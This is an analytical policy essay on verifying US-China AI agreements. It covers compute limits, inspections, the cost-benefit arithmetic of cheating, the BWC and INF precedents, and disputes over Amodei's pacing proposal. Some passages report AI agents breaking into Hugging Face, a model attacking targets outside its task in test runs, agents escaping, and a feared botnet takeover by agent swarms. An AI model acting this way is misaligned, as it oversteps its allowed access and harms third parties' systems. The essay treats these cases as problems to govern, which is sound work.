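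A secret training project needs engineers, electricians and suppliers, any of whom might reveal what satellites cannot detect. Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, but Baker and colleagues warn that their value depends on how many people know about the project and how loyal they are. An engineer who told foreign inspectors about a secret government project could face espionage charges, so an agreement would have to protect such reports explicitly. Intelligence agencies can recruit sources or intercept messages without anyone's permission, but they are often reluctant to show their evidence, which makes it hard to convince the accused government or anyone else.

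### Readiness and cost

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil et al., 2024) sorts the methods into those that need no cooperation from the other side, those that need access for inspectors, and those that need an agreement about hardware. The methods that reveal most about what a chip is doing generally need the most cooperation, and they are also the least developed. The table draws mainly on *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), which rates 20 methods for readiness.

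| Method | Does it need the other side's cooperation? | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Satellites and other intelligence | No | In use |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Partly | Ready with little preparation (Baker and colleagues) |
| On-site inspection | Yes | Ready once inspectors have access |
| Chip register | Yes | Needs engineering but no new science |
| Remote checks of a chip's location | Yes | Near-term for the software version |
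| Network taps and power sensors | Yes | Pilots and laboratory tests |
| Metering on the chip and proof of training | Yes | Needs research |

Ansari cites an estimate that on-chip meters would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that the new chips would take another four years to spread. If work had begun when Ansari wrote in April 2026, the meters would become widespread between late 2031 and early 2034.

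Few researchers have estimated what these measures would cost. Location checks are an exception. In these checks, trusted servers time a chip's reply to a coded message. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a limit on how far away the chip can be. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) selected methods that governments could introduce within about a year, but judged their costs without formal modelling. Neither government could yet say what a full system would cost.

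### What a compute limit misses

Even if inspectors could count computing operations perfectly, a fixed limit would allow more capable models as algorithms improve. Suppose better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given ability every year. After three years, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would permit a model that would have needed 8 × 10²⁵ when the governments signed the agreement. They could keep lowering the limit, but the agreement would then cover more companies and smaller buildings, and violations would be harder to detect.

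The United States and China could also try to restrict the research that makes training more efficient. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) notes that researchers need compute to test their ideas and that few people can advance the frontier, both of which would help inspectors. But it also predicts that AI will do more of the research. Inspectors might then have fewer people to interview.

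A developer can also raise a model's abilities without a large new training run. Ansari lists fine-tuning an existing model, distilling a stronger one, enlarging a model after its initial training, and letting a finished model compute for longer on each task. Anyone can fine-tune an open-weight model with far less compute than its original training took. A limit on training does not affect copies already in circulation.

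Sytsma (2026), in *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation*, argues that once a leading developer has demonstrated a capability, it tends to become cheaper to reproduce, so more people find it worth acquiring. A compute limit agreed by the United States and China could therefore delay a dangerous capability, perhaps long enough for defenders to prepare, but it would be a poor way to keep that capability from criminals permanently.

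### When cheating pays

Inspectors don't have to catch every breach. They have to catch enough of them that a government expects to lose by cheating. Let G be what it gains from an undetected breach, L what it loses if caught, and d the probability of detection, with both G and L measured against keeping the agreement. A government that cheats can expect (1 − d)G − dL. That figure is negative, so compliance pays, when

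d > G/(G + L).

Suppose, for illustration, that G is 1 and L is 4, since nobody has measured either. The chance of detection then has to be above 20 per cent. Five independent inspections that each catch 5 per cent of breaches are enough, because together they catch 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 per cent.

If G is 16 and L is still 4, the required probability rises to 80 per cent, and the inspectors need 32 such visits. The governments could instead raise the penalty, but L would have to reach 64 to bring the required probability back to 20 per cent. The United States already restricts China's access to chips and taxes its exports, so it has fewer penalties left to threaten.

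G depends on what leaders believe about AI. War on the Rocks quotes Trump as saying "whoever wins AI wins." A leader who takes that literally, or who accepts Bessent's claim that nothing would matter if China won, will see a successful breach as worth almost any penalty. The more officials describe AI as a race with a single prize, the more inspection they would need before they could trust an agreement.

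The calculation also assumes that the inspections are independent. A government that hides a data centre from the first team will probably hide it from the next four too. This is a good reason to combine different methods, as Baker and colleagues recommend, because another method might still catch a government that had deceived the cameras. If six independent methods each caught a quarter of breaches, together they would catch 82 per cent.

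### Detection in time

Catching a breach helps only if the other country can still respond. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, modelled a pause between a leader and a follower who is six months behind. In Gan's main example, keeping the agreement is worth 2.5 to each country, an unanswered breach is worth 3.2 to the country that commits it, and an open race is worth 1.0 to each. The gain from an unanswered breach, G, is 0.7. The loss from being caught, L, is 1.5, because the only penalty is a return to the race. The threshold is therefore 32 per cent.

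Inspectors could stop 32 per cent of attempted breaches even if they took an average of 31 months to discover one, since some discoveries would come much earlier. The other 68 per cent would still succeed. A government that regarded one successful breach as a catastrophe would want much better odds, even if its rival had no rational motive to cheat.

In Gan's model, both countries keep adding chips during the pause. The follower would need 12 months to catch up with the leader if it cheated at the start, but less than six if it began cheating after two years, so inspectors would have to work faster and spend more. At the assumed cost of monitoring, both countries would have reason to keep the agreement for almost 19 months. Halving the cost would extend that to nearly 32 months, and doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start. If the follower began with as much compute as the leader,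 it could catch up in 4.4 months, and cooperation would also fail from the start.

Gan chose these figures to illustrate the argument, so the dates are not forecasts. The more reliable general point is that a pause becomes harder to enforce the longer it allows unlimited chip building. Negotiators could also limit the growth in chips, or agree to review the pause every few months.

### Two weapons treaties

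The Biological Weapons Convention banned the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provided no inspectors. It opened for signature in 1972, after the United States had given up such weapons on its own. A country that suspected a breach could complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union joined the Biological Weapons Convention and then expanded its weapons programme, much of it inside an apparently civilian organisation called Biopreparat. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and American analysts suspected a military leak but could not prove it. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only after Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior Biopreparat scientist, defected to Britain in 1989. Russia's president, Boris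 Yeltsin, acknowledged the military's responsibility for the leak in 1992. Negotiators later tried to add inspections to the convention, but the United States rejected their draft in 2001, arguing that it would expose military and commercial secrets without catching cheats.

The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 went much better. The United States and the Soviet Union gave up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, destroying 2,692 by 1991. Because the limit was zero, a single missile found after that date would have been a breach. Inspectors watched the destruction and visited bases at short notice. American inspectors also lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk and X-rayed containers large enough to hold a banned missile, while Soviet inspectors did similar work in Utah.

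The treaty allowed one Soviet missile that looked much like a banned one, so inspectors measured radiation from the warheads to tell them apart. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test. Researchers who study the inner workings of models cannot yet produce evidence of dangerous behaviour that all experts would accept.

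The INF inspections ended in 2001. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. The United States withdrew from the treaty in 2019. Good verification helped the treaty work for many years, but could not make either country want to keep the treaty.

AI resembles both cases. A large data centre is like a missile factory, since outsiders can find it and count what goes in. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes the closest equivalent to the gate at Votkinsk, a device that would record the data entering and leaving a data centre, but it is so far only a schematic design. A trained model is more like a biological weapons programme, because it fits in a small space, can have a civilian purpose and is easy to reproduce. The INF Treaty is therefore a better model for limits on large training runs than for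 limits on what people do with the trained models.

### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

The United States and China have already tried a cyber agreement without inspectors. In September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of trade secrets by hacking "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors". The agreement did not cover ordinary espionage. American officials had threatened sanctions before Xi's visit, which gave China a reason to agree.

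In 2016 the American security company FireEye found that intrusions from China had fallen markedly, but that the decline had begun in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. Xi was reorganising the armed forces at the time, and the United States had just charged five Chinese officers with hacking American companies. The agreement may have reinforced a change already happening.

In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior NSA official, said China had gone well beyond the agreement's limits. The next month American prosecutors charged two Chinese men over a long hacking campaign and linked them to China's Ministry of State Security. Beijing denied the accusations and said it opposed commercial hacking.

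The two governments had no common procedure for settling the dispute. American investigators could trace an intrusion to China and still be unable to show that the Chinese government supported it or meant to help a company. A rule on AI would be easier to check if it covered an act that victims can observe, regardless of the intention behind it. The threat of punishment for breaking the rule also has to remain credible. The United States imposed broad tariffs on China during 2018, partly because of technology theft, and this may have left it with less to threaten over any particular intrusion.

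### Could inspectors do the job now?

Choussat and Khoja (2026), in *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, propose that the United States and China place inspectors inside each other's leading AI companies. They think the search for devices to verify compliance has distracted people from this easier method. The inspectors could read messages, code and computing records, question employees and walk around the data centres, but could not change anything. Because companies already keep detailed records of their experiments, Choussat and Khoja believe inspectors could check even quite specific rules, such as a ban on AI systems doing AI research on their own.

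This would also give each country's inspectors close access to the other's most valuable secrets. Choussat and Khoja reply that states can already steal much of this information, so openness would give away less than it seems to. But a company that loses some secrets to hackers still has reason to protect the rest. In September, American agencies accused Chinese companies of distilling American laboratories' models. It is hard to imagine those agencies inviting Chinese officials to read the same laboratories' code.

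Access to a company's records would not guarantee that inspectors understood them either. In July, OpenAI could read all its own records and still took days to notice that its agents had broken into Hugging Face. A large forbidden training run should be easier to spot because it would occupy thousands of chips for weeks.

Others expect technical verification to be possible fairly soon. Harack and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that governments could verify rules on AI in data centres within a few years if they made a serious effort. Companies have begun some of the work. In *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, the engineering company Amodo describes its own pilot, which uses network taps on one rack of H200 chips. Another company, Lucid Computing, is letting a government-funded team attack its test equipment and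 publish the results, including failures. IFP, an American think tank, wants Washington to use its AI dialogue with Beijing to prepare verification measures.

A pilot on one rack is much simpler than a national system that has to withstand a hostile government. Even very good devices would not solve the problem of hidden data centres. The optimists have the better case on large, declared sites, but the sceptics are more convincing about small or secret ones.

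Even with a perfect verification device, a government would have to decide how much doubt to accept. In 1963 the United States wanted at least seven inspections a year to check for secret underground nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* points out that both numbers were political judgments. In the end, the two sides banned tests everywhere except underground, where checking would have required intrusive inspections.

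Special inspections also depend on one government being willing to accuse another. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, notes that countries have tended not to demand such inspections when a great power backs the suspect. In a US-China agreement, the suspect would itself be a great power. AMC Insights proposes that unusual computing activity should trigger an inspection automatically, so that neither government would have to accuse the other first.

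### Rules that need less checking

The 1963 treaty suggests starting with limits that are easy to check or that neither side would gain much by breaking. The narrow rules on access, agents, tests and military decisions meet those conditions to different degrees.

When a company sells access to a closed model, testers from the other country could fairly easily check that it refuses to help with biological or chemical weapons. They could open accounts and try agreed questions, as long as the company did not alter its answers for them. They would learn nothing about private versions of the model, but a government would gain little by breaking the rule, so G would be small.

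If a company's agents enter someone else's computers, the victim may notice without an inspector. Tracing the agents to their owner is harder, as the Hugging Face case showed. For this rule, d is the probability of identifying the culprit, which may be much lower than the probability of noticing the attack. Companies could raise d by searching their agents' records when the other government asks.

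The duty to stop a test when agents escape is harder to verify, because the whole incident may happen inside one company. Each government could make its own regulator responsible and share a summary of serious cases, but the other government would have to take much of this on trust. A company would gain little by cheating, at most a few weeks of uninterrupted work. An employee who knew that the company had ignored an escape could also report it within their own country, without contacting a foreign government.

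A promise that only people will decide to use nuclear weapons is the hardest of the four to verify. CSET's *AI Verification* suggests looking for AI chips in a weapon's subsystems and checking which functions they control. Neither country is likely to let the other examine its nuclear command system that closely. They can still make the promise, because neither gains by letting a machine start a nuclear war, and either would lose little by keeping the promise while the other cheated.

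## Why declarations by one country or one company are disputed

Unlike a promise about nuclear decisions, a limit on AI development can disadvantage a country or company that keeps to it alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, proposed starting with commitments by individual companies and working towards cooperation with China. The Chinese government replied that no country or company could solve the problem by itself.

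### Amodei's essay and Beijing's replies

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September 2026, Amodei argued that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors. The Hugging Face break-in had also alarmed him. He feared that in six to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

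Amodei proposed three steps. Every frontier company would give a team of outside evaluators nearly the same access as its employees, so that the evaluators could check whether it kept its safety commitments. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common standards and on limits to the pace of development, with some help from their governments. Democratic governments would also try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. Amodei wanted companies to take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it, but he did not want them to stop training models.

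Amodei wanted both to cooperate with China and to stay ahead of it. He wrote that global pacing "will require cooperation with China" (KPBS, *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development*, 2026). But he also wanted any American slowdown to be "limited by the lead" over authoritarian countries (quoted in Shultz, *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China*, 2026). He would protect that lead by keeping advanced chips and chipmaking equipment from China and cracking down on unauthorised distillation. He agreed with Bessent that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger", because Chinese developers would either run risks that American ones were avoiding or succeed and let China dominate democracies militarily.

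In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but finds this reasoning incomplete. Bauschard argues that Amodei fears advanced AI will escape its makers' control, yet assumes a Chinese system would obey the Chinese government. Bauschard also warns that Beijing might see an overwhelming American lead as a reason to act before it is too late.

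The American lead is probably too short for Amodei's purpose, since he thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the danger. CAISI and AISI have put leading Chinese models only four to eight months behind, and slowing down by that much would gain American companies less time than he wanted. Stricter chip controls might lengthen the lead, but otherwise Chinese companies would have to slow down too. The plan therefore depends on Beijing's cooperation, and Amodei offered little in return.

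Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. He also said OpenAI would let independent evaluators in. Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, expressed support, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. Trump called the efforts to slow AI down a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China overtake the United States, KPBS reported.

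The first public response from Chinese state media was a Global Times editorial on 13 September. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" and accused Amodei of trying to exclude China from global AI governance, according to The Standard's *China state newspaper blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The phrase came from the Global Times, although Alberto attributes it to Xi. The editorial also argued that shutting China out would increase the risk of losing control of AI.

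The Foreign Ministry's reply the next day was milder, though its official English translation made it sound more dismissive. In Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026), spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. Global Times translated the first term as "spreading threat narratives", which is closer to the Chinese quoted by etnet, a Hong Kong financial news service (散播各種威脅敘事). "Fear-mongering" suggests that Guo was dismissing the dangers of AI, but "threat narratives" could equally mean Amodei's warnings about China, which were part of the question he was asked.

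Bloomberg asked the ministry to clarify, and the ministry published a written answer in *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun's Regular Press Conference on September 15, 2026*. Guo said AI was developing so fast that countries had to strengthen safeguards promptly "to prevent it from getting out of control". He also called for a global framework under the United Nations and said, in Xinhua's paraphrase, that "no single country or enterprise" could develop effective solutions on its own.

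An American limit does not stop a Chinese model, so the claim is hard to dispute in practice. It is also a claim about who may write the rules. *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms* (Lim, 2026) concludes that Beijing wants to take part as an equal when countries set AI standards. Critics of a unilateral declaration may object that the declarer gains from it, that outsiders cannot check it, that the declarer can withdraw it, or that the people it affects had no say. These objections call for different remedies.

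### The declarer's interest in the result

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) believes that Amodei is sincere but doesn't want him to set the rules. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and claimed a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf argues that every part of the plan would benefit the company, for example by making its rivals adopt tests it already runs.

The conflict of interest looks worse from Beijing. In June the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* cited reports that Anthropic had placed half a dozen engineers with the NSA to conduct offensive cyber operations, "presumably against China and Iran". If the reports are right, no Chinese official could treat Anthropic as a neutral judge of how fast China should develop AI.

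A claim can serve whoever makes it and still be true. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, OpenAI said GPT-6 Astra was its first model to reach "Critical" for cyber capabilities, the highest level in the company's own Preparedness Framework. The 2025 version of the framework reserved that level for models that could, for instance, find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help.

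OpenAI accepted restrictions along with this finding: it limited the full cyber capabilities to a small group of testers, and the version on general sale refuses advanced hacking requests. The label also helped OpenAI by advertising the model's power two days before the release began. The finding is still fairly believable, since a company looking only for publicity could have got it with fewer restrictions on its product. A company deserves more suspicion when it places its model just below a threshold and so avoids the restrictions.

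The larger problem is that OpenAI wrote the scale, ran the tests and chose the safeguards. It had announced in August that it would rewrite its safety rules, according to Axios. Beijing can take the Astra finding as a warning about one American model, but it has no reason to accept OpenAI's scale as a standard for Chinese models.

### Claims that outsiders cannot check

AISI independently tested Astra before its release, with OpenAI's cyber filters switched off. According to The Next Web, Astra completed a simulated attack on targets outside its task in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for an earlier OpenAI model. This result supports OpenAI's caution but does not confirm the Critical rating, because the test measured how often the model went outside its task. AISI could run the test only because it had early access to the model.

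Amodei's embedded evaluators are meant to make such checks routine. Karpf doubts they would stay independent. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but governments require those supervisors. If the evaluators earn much less than the Anthropic employees beside them, Karpf expects them to apply for jobs at Anthropic. If they earn as much, he expects the money to come from the company's investors. He compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron before its collapse. He also quotes another critic, SE Gyges, who says Anthropic could revoke any authority held by METR, the evaluator Amodei gives as an example.

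These arguments show that evaluators might lose their independence, but they could still learn something. METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in revealed many embarrassing details about OpenAI's agents, even though OpenAI decided which days the investigation covered. Evaluators' findings would be much harder to dismiss if they could choose what to examine and publish the results without the company's permission.

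Voluntary checks have reached as far as the White House accord of 29 September, which Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) says the accord advocates steps similar to embedded evaluators. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but it has no legal force.

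An external auditor is better than a company's own word if it can report a breach to someone with the power to act. For Beijing, though, the accord is still a promise by American companies to an American president. A Chinese laboratory cannot repeat safety tests from an auditor's assurance alone, but it could try to repeat them on the models it can access if the companies published the scores and methods behind their safety claims.

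### Pledges that a company can withdraw

Anthropic had promised since 2023 to pause development if its safeguards could not keep up with its models' abilities. It dropped that promise in a new version of its policy, effective 24 February 2026. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Less than seven months later, Amodei asked the whole industry to slow down.

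The change does not prove bad faith. A promise to stop alone is hardest to keep when the danger is high and a rival is close behind, which is also when others most need the company to keep it. Letting evaluators in is much easier, so that commitment may last longer. Anthropic said in November that the evaluators had started work. In the same month, Amodei wrote that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever came to believe that it could not do so safely, which Anthropic would again judge for itself.

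California's SB 53 gives companies' promises some legal force by requiring large AI developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. But these promises bind a developer only until it changes its framework, which it may do if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

Amodei thinks competition can partly substitute for law. When people join Anthropic because of a particular safety practice, he tells them to mention it to the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become more interested in it. Altman's quick promise to admit evaluators is consistent with this. The effect is probably weaker between the United States and China, because few engineers choose between Anthropic and DeepSeek.

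In his November essay, Amodei conceded much of the objection by calling for legislation, including required testing, embedded evaluators and speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement. But laws and government orders can change too. On his first day back in office in 2025, Trump revoked Biden's main executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government.

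### Rules made without those they affect

In February 2023 the United States presented a Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy at a conference in The Hague. Countries that endorse it promise, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it and make sure they can switch it off if it acts in ways they didn't intend. The declaration isn't legally binding and doesn't provide for inspections. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, but China has not.

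The United States based the first version largely on its own military policy, then revised the text with other governments and reissued it that November. The first version called for human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, but the revised version omitted this. A year later, in Lima, Xi and Biden together affirmed that humans should control those decisions.

China did not join an American declaration that originally contained the principle, but later accepted the principle in a statement that its own diplomats had helped to word. This is good evidence that having a say matters to Beijing. It is not conclusive, because the American declaration also included many duties that China may have disliked for other reasons.

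Shultz makes a similar objection within the United States. He thinks the founder of a technology company has no business recommending foreign policy. Falcucci, in a reader's letter to The Straits Times titled *Anthropic CEO’s China framing may spook the West out of AI cooperation*, argues that Amodei's language left Beijing little room to engage. Falcucci would have emphasised what both countries stand to lose.

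An agreement between the United States and China would not satisfy everyone either. Writing from New Delhi, Kumari (2026) points out in *AI slow down* that the two powers' decisions could govern AI in countries that had no part in them. China agreed to a bilateral dialogue with the United States ten days after calling for a framework built by all countries.

### China's proposals under the same test

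The two main alternatives China offers are governance through the United Nations and the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a body that China promoted. Twenty-nine countries signed WAICO's founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The signatories came from Asia, Africa, Latin America and Europe, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 20, 2026*, so the United States was not among them.

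China, like Anthropic, has an interest in the result. Countries that build on China's open models may come to depend on Chinese developers. On the weekend when Amodei published his essay, Xi announced at a summit of the BRICS group of emerging economies that China would help set up an open-source AI community for the group, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on September 14, 2026*. China has also offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training programmes over five years and plans to let 30 countries use its AI weather-warning system, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian’s Regular Press Conference on July 17, 2026*. The recipients may benefit a great deal, and China also gains influence.

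In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on July 16, 2026*, a reporter for China's state broadcaster asked about claims that Beijing was courting poorer countries to gain dominance in AI. Lin answered that China opposed ideological dividing lines and a "technological blockade". That is a fair complaint about American policy, but it does not address the claims.

Neither proposal would do much to let outsiders check Chinese models. The ministry presents WAICO mainly as a way to bring AI to more countries and give them a stronger voice. The United Nations' scientific panel on AI can't send inspectors into a laboratory. China and the United States could each veto any Security Council punishment for a breach.

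Treaties are harder to abandon than company policies, which is an advantage of China's approach. But a treaty restricts its members only in ways they have agreed to, and an organisation for sharing technology need not restrict anyone's models.

The United Nations is the best forum for giving countries a say, because each has one vote in the General Assembly. In 2024 the assembly adopted an American resolution on safe and trustworthy AI and a Chinese one on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. Each government co-sponsored the other's resolution. Both resolutions deal with civilian AI and are not binding, which probably made them easier to support.

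WAICO is open to the same objection as the American declaration of 2023, because one power promoted it and others signed up. At the Shanghai conference, China also issued a chair's statement, which it said drew on extensive consultations with other participants. No one else had to sign the statement, and China alone decided its contents.

### When a state's word binds it in law

A state can be legally bound by a promise it makes on its own. In 1973 Australia and New Zealand asked the International Court of Justice to stop France from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere over the South Pacific. France refused to take part, but during 1974 its president and ministers said publicly that that year's atmospheric tests would be the last. The court ruled in December that these statements were legally binding because France had made them in public and, in the court's view, intended to be bound.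 No other state had to accept the promise or offer anything in return.

The court closed the case on that basis, with six of its 15 judges dissenting. It is doubtful that French officials thought they were making a legal promise, but France did not test in the atmosphere again.

In 2006 the International Law Commission, a United Nations body of legal experts, set out principles based on this case and others. A president, prime minister or foreign minister can bind a state by a public declaration, spoken or written. Other ministers may be able to do so within their own fields. The promise has to be clear and specific, and where there is doubt, it should be read narrowly. The state cannot revoke the promise arbitrarily. Whether a revocation is arbitrary depends on what the declaration said about ending it, how far others have relied on it and whether circumstances have fundamentally changed.

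Trump's "joint guardrails" and Xi's call to keep AI "always under human control" are too vague to meet this standard. Bessent's account of the Shenzhen understanding could not bind China, because one state's declaration creates no duty for another state unless that state has clearly accepted it.

A later case makes it harder for Washington and Beijing to rely on such declarations. In 1986 a chamber of the same court ruled on a border dispute between Burkina Faso and Mali. Mali's president had told journalists that his country would accept a commission's decision on the border. The judges found no binding promise, partly because the two countries could easily have signed an agreement instead. The United States and China are already talking, so judges might ask why they had not signed one either.

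The International Court of Justice would probably never rule on whether a US or Chinese declaration is binding. Neither country accepts the court's general jurisdiction, so one could not sue the other there without its consent. The International Law Commission's 2006 principles on unilateral declarations also apply only to states, so Anthropic can't bind itself under international law by publishing an essay.

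### Biological weapons and satellites

On 25 November 1969, President Richard Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons and limit its research to defence, without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same. The American armed forces had little use for germs, which act slowly and unpredictably, and they already had nuclear weapons. Germ weapons could also give poorer countries a cheap means of mass killing, so the United States stood to gain if nobody had them.

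Nixon's renunciation of biological weapons was only one cause of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972. Britain had proposed a treaty in July 1969, and Nixon backed it. The Soviet Union insisted for more than a year that the same treaty ban chemical weapons, and negotiations moved quickly after it gave way in 1971. Nixon's renunciation made it difficult to accuse Washington of asking others to give up weapons it meant to keep. It could not ensure that other countries would comply, and the Soviet Union secretly went on making biological weapons.

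The Biden administration tried something similar in space in April 2022, when Vice-President Kamala Harris announced that the United States would no longer test missiles by destroying satellites. Such tests scatter debris that can damage other spacecraft. China's test in 2007 produced more than 3,000 pieces large enough to track, and a Russian one in November 2021 produced about 1,500. In December 2022 the UN General Assembly voted 155 to nine to call on all countries to make the same commitment.

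More than 35 countries have pledged not to conduct destructive tests of anti-satellite missiles, but most of them had no such tests to give up. Only four countries have ever destroyed a satellite with a missile: the United States, Russia, China and India. Russia and China voted against the UN resolution calling for the pledge, and India abstained. China does not appear to have joined since.

Chinese diplomats complained that the pledge covered only testing and left countries free to develop, produce and use the weapons. They pointed out that the United States had already finished its own tests. China and Russia had proposed a treaty against placing weapons in space, which the United States rejected as impossible to verify. Beijing may also want to keep the option of testing. On 15 September 2026, the same day as the written answer on AI, AFP asked the Foreign Ministry whether China had weapons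 in space. Guo said China opposed turning space into a "warzone" but did not say whether it had weapons there.

### What the successful declarations had in common

China also makes unilateral declarations. It has promised since 1964 not to use nuclear weapons first, and it announced a moratorium on nuclear tests on 29 July 1996. In *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning’s Regular Press Conference on July 30, 2026*, the ministry said that China had kept the moratorium ever since and had made a "historic contribution" to the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty.

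The claim is somewhat generous. China carried out a test on the day it announced the moratorium, when treaty negotiations were nearly over and the other four recognised nuclear powers had already stopped testing. American officials have since accused China of secret tests, which Beijing denies. China and the United States have both signed the treaty but not ratified it, and it has never entered into force. Even so, the moratorium shows that Beijing does not object in principle to one country acting first.

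| Declaration | Cost to the declarer | Could outsiders see a breach? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| US renunciation of biological weapons, 1969 | Low | Rarely | A treaty within three years, which the Soviet Union broke |
| French end to atmospheric nuclear tests, 1974 | Low, because France could test underground | Yes, from the fallout | France kept its word |
| Chinese moratorium on nuclear tests, 1996 | Moderate, because the other four powers had stopped | Yes, except for very small tests | A treaty that is still not in force |
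| US pledge on anti-satellite tests, 2022 | Low | Yes, from the debris | Many countries joined, but not China, Russia or India |
| Anthropic's pledge to pause, 2023 | High if a rival is close | Only partly | Anthropic dropped it in 2026 |

In each of the four declarations by states, the government gave up a specific activity that it could do without. Outsiders could see a breach, which helps explain why France and China would have found it hard to cheat openly, but this did not bring China into the satellite pledge. The 1969 and 1996 declarations also had the advantage that negotiators were already working on a treaty that rivals had helped to shape. In 2022, by contrast, the United States wrote the satellite pledge first and then asked others to copy it.

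Some of the narrow rules on AI would suit this approach. Trump and Xi could each declare publicly, in identical words, that only a person may decide to use nuclear weapons. Neither could complain of having had no say, because they would have negotiated the wording together. They could do the same with the rule against AI agents breaking into other people's computers, since victims would notice some of the breaches.

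Slowing AI development by declaration is much harder, because it is expensive, outsiders can see little of it, and a rival that keeps going benefits directly. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* nevertheless recommends starting with US regulation and extending it to other countries later. The group argues that this would slow China as well, because Chinese companies would have less capable American models to draw on. That would give negotiators more time. Under Amodei's rule, however, the American companies would have to speed up again once their lead ran out, even if the negotiators had not finished.
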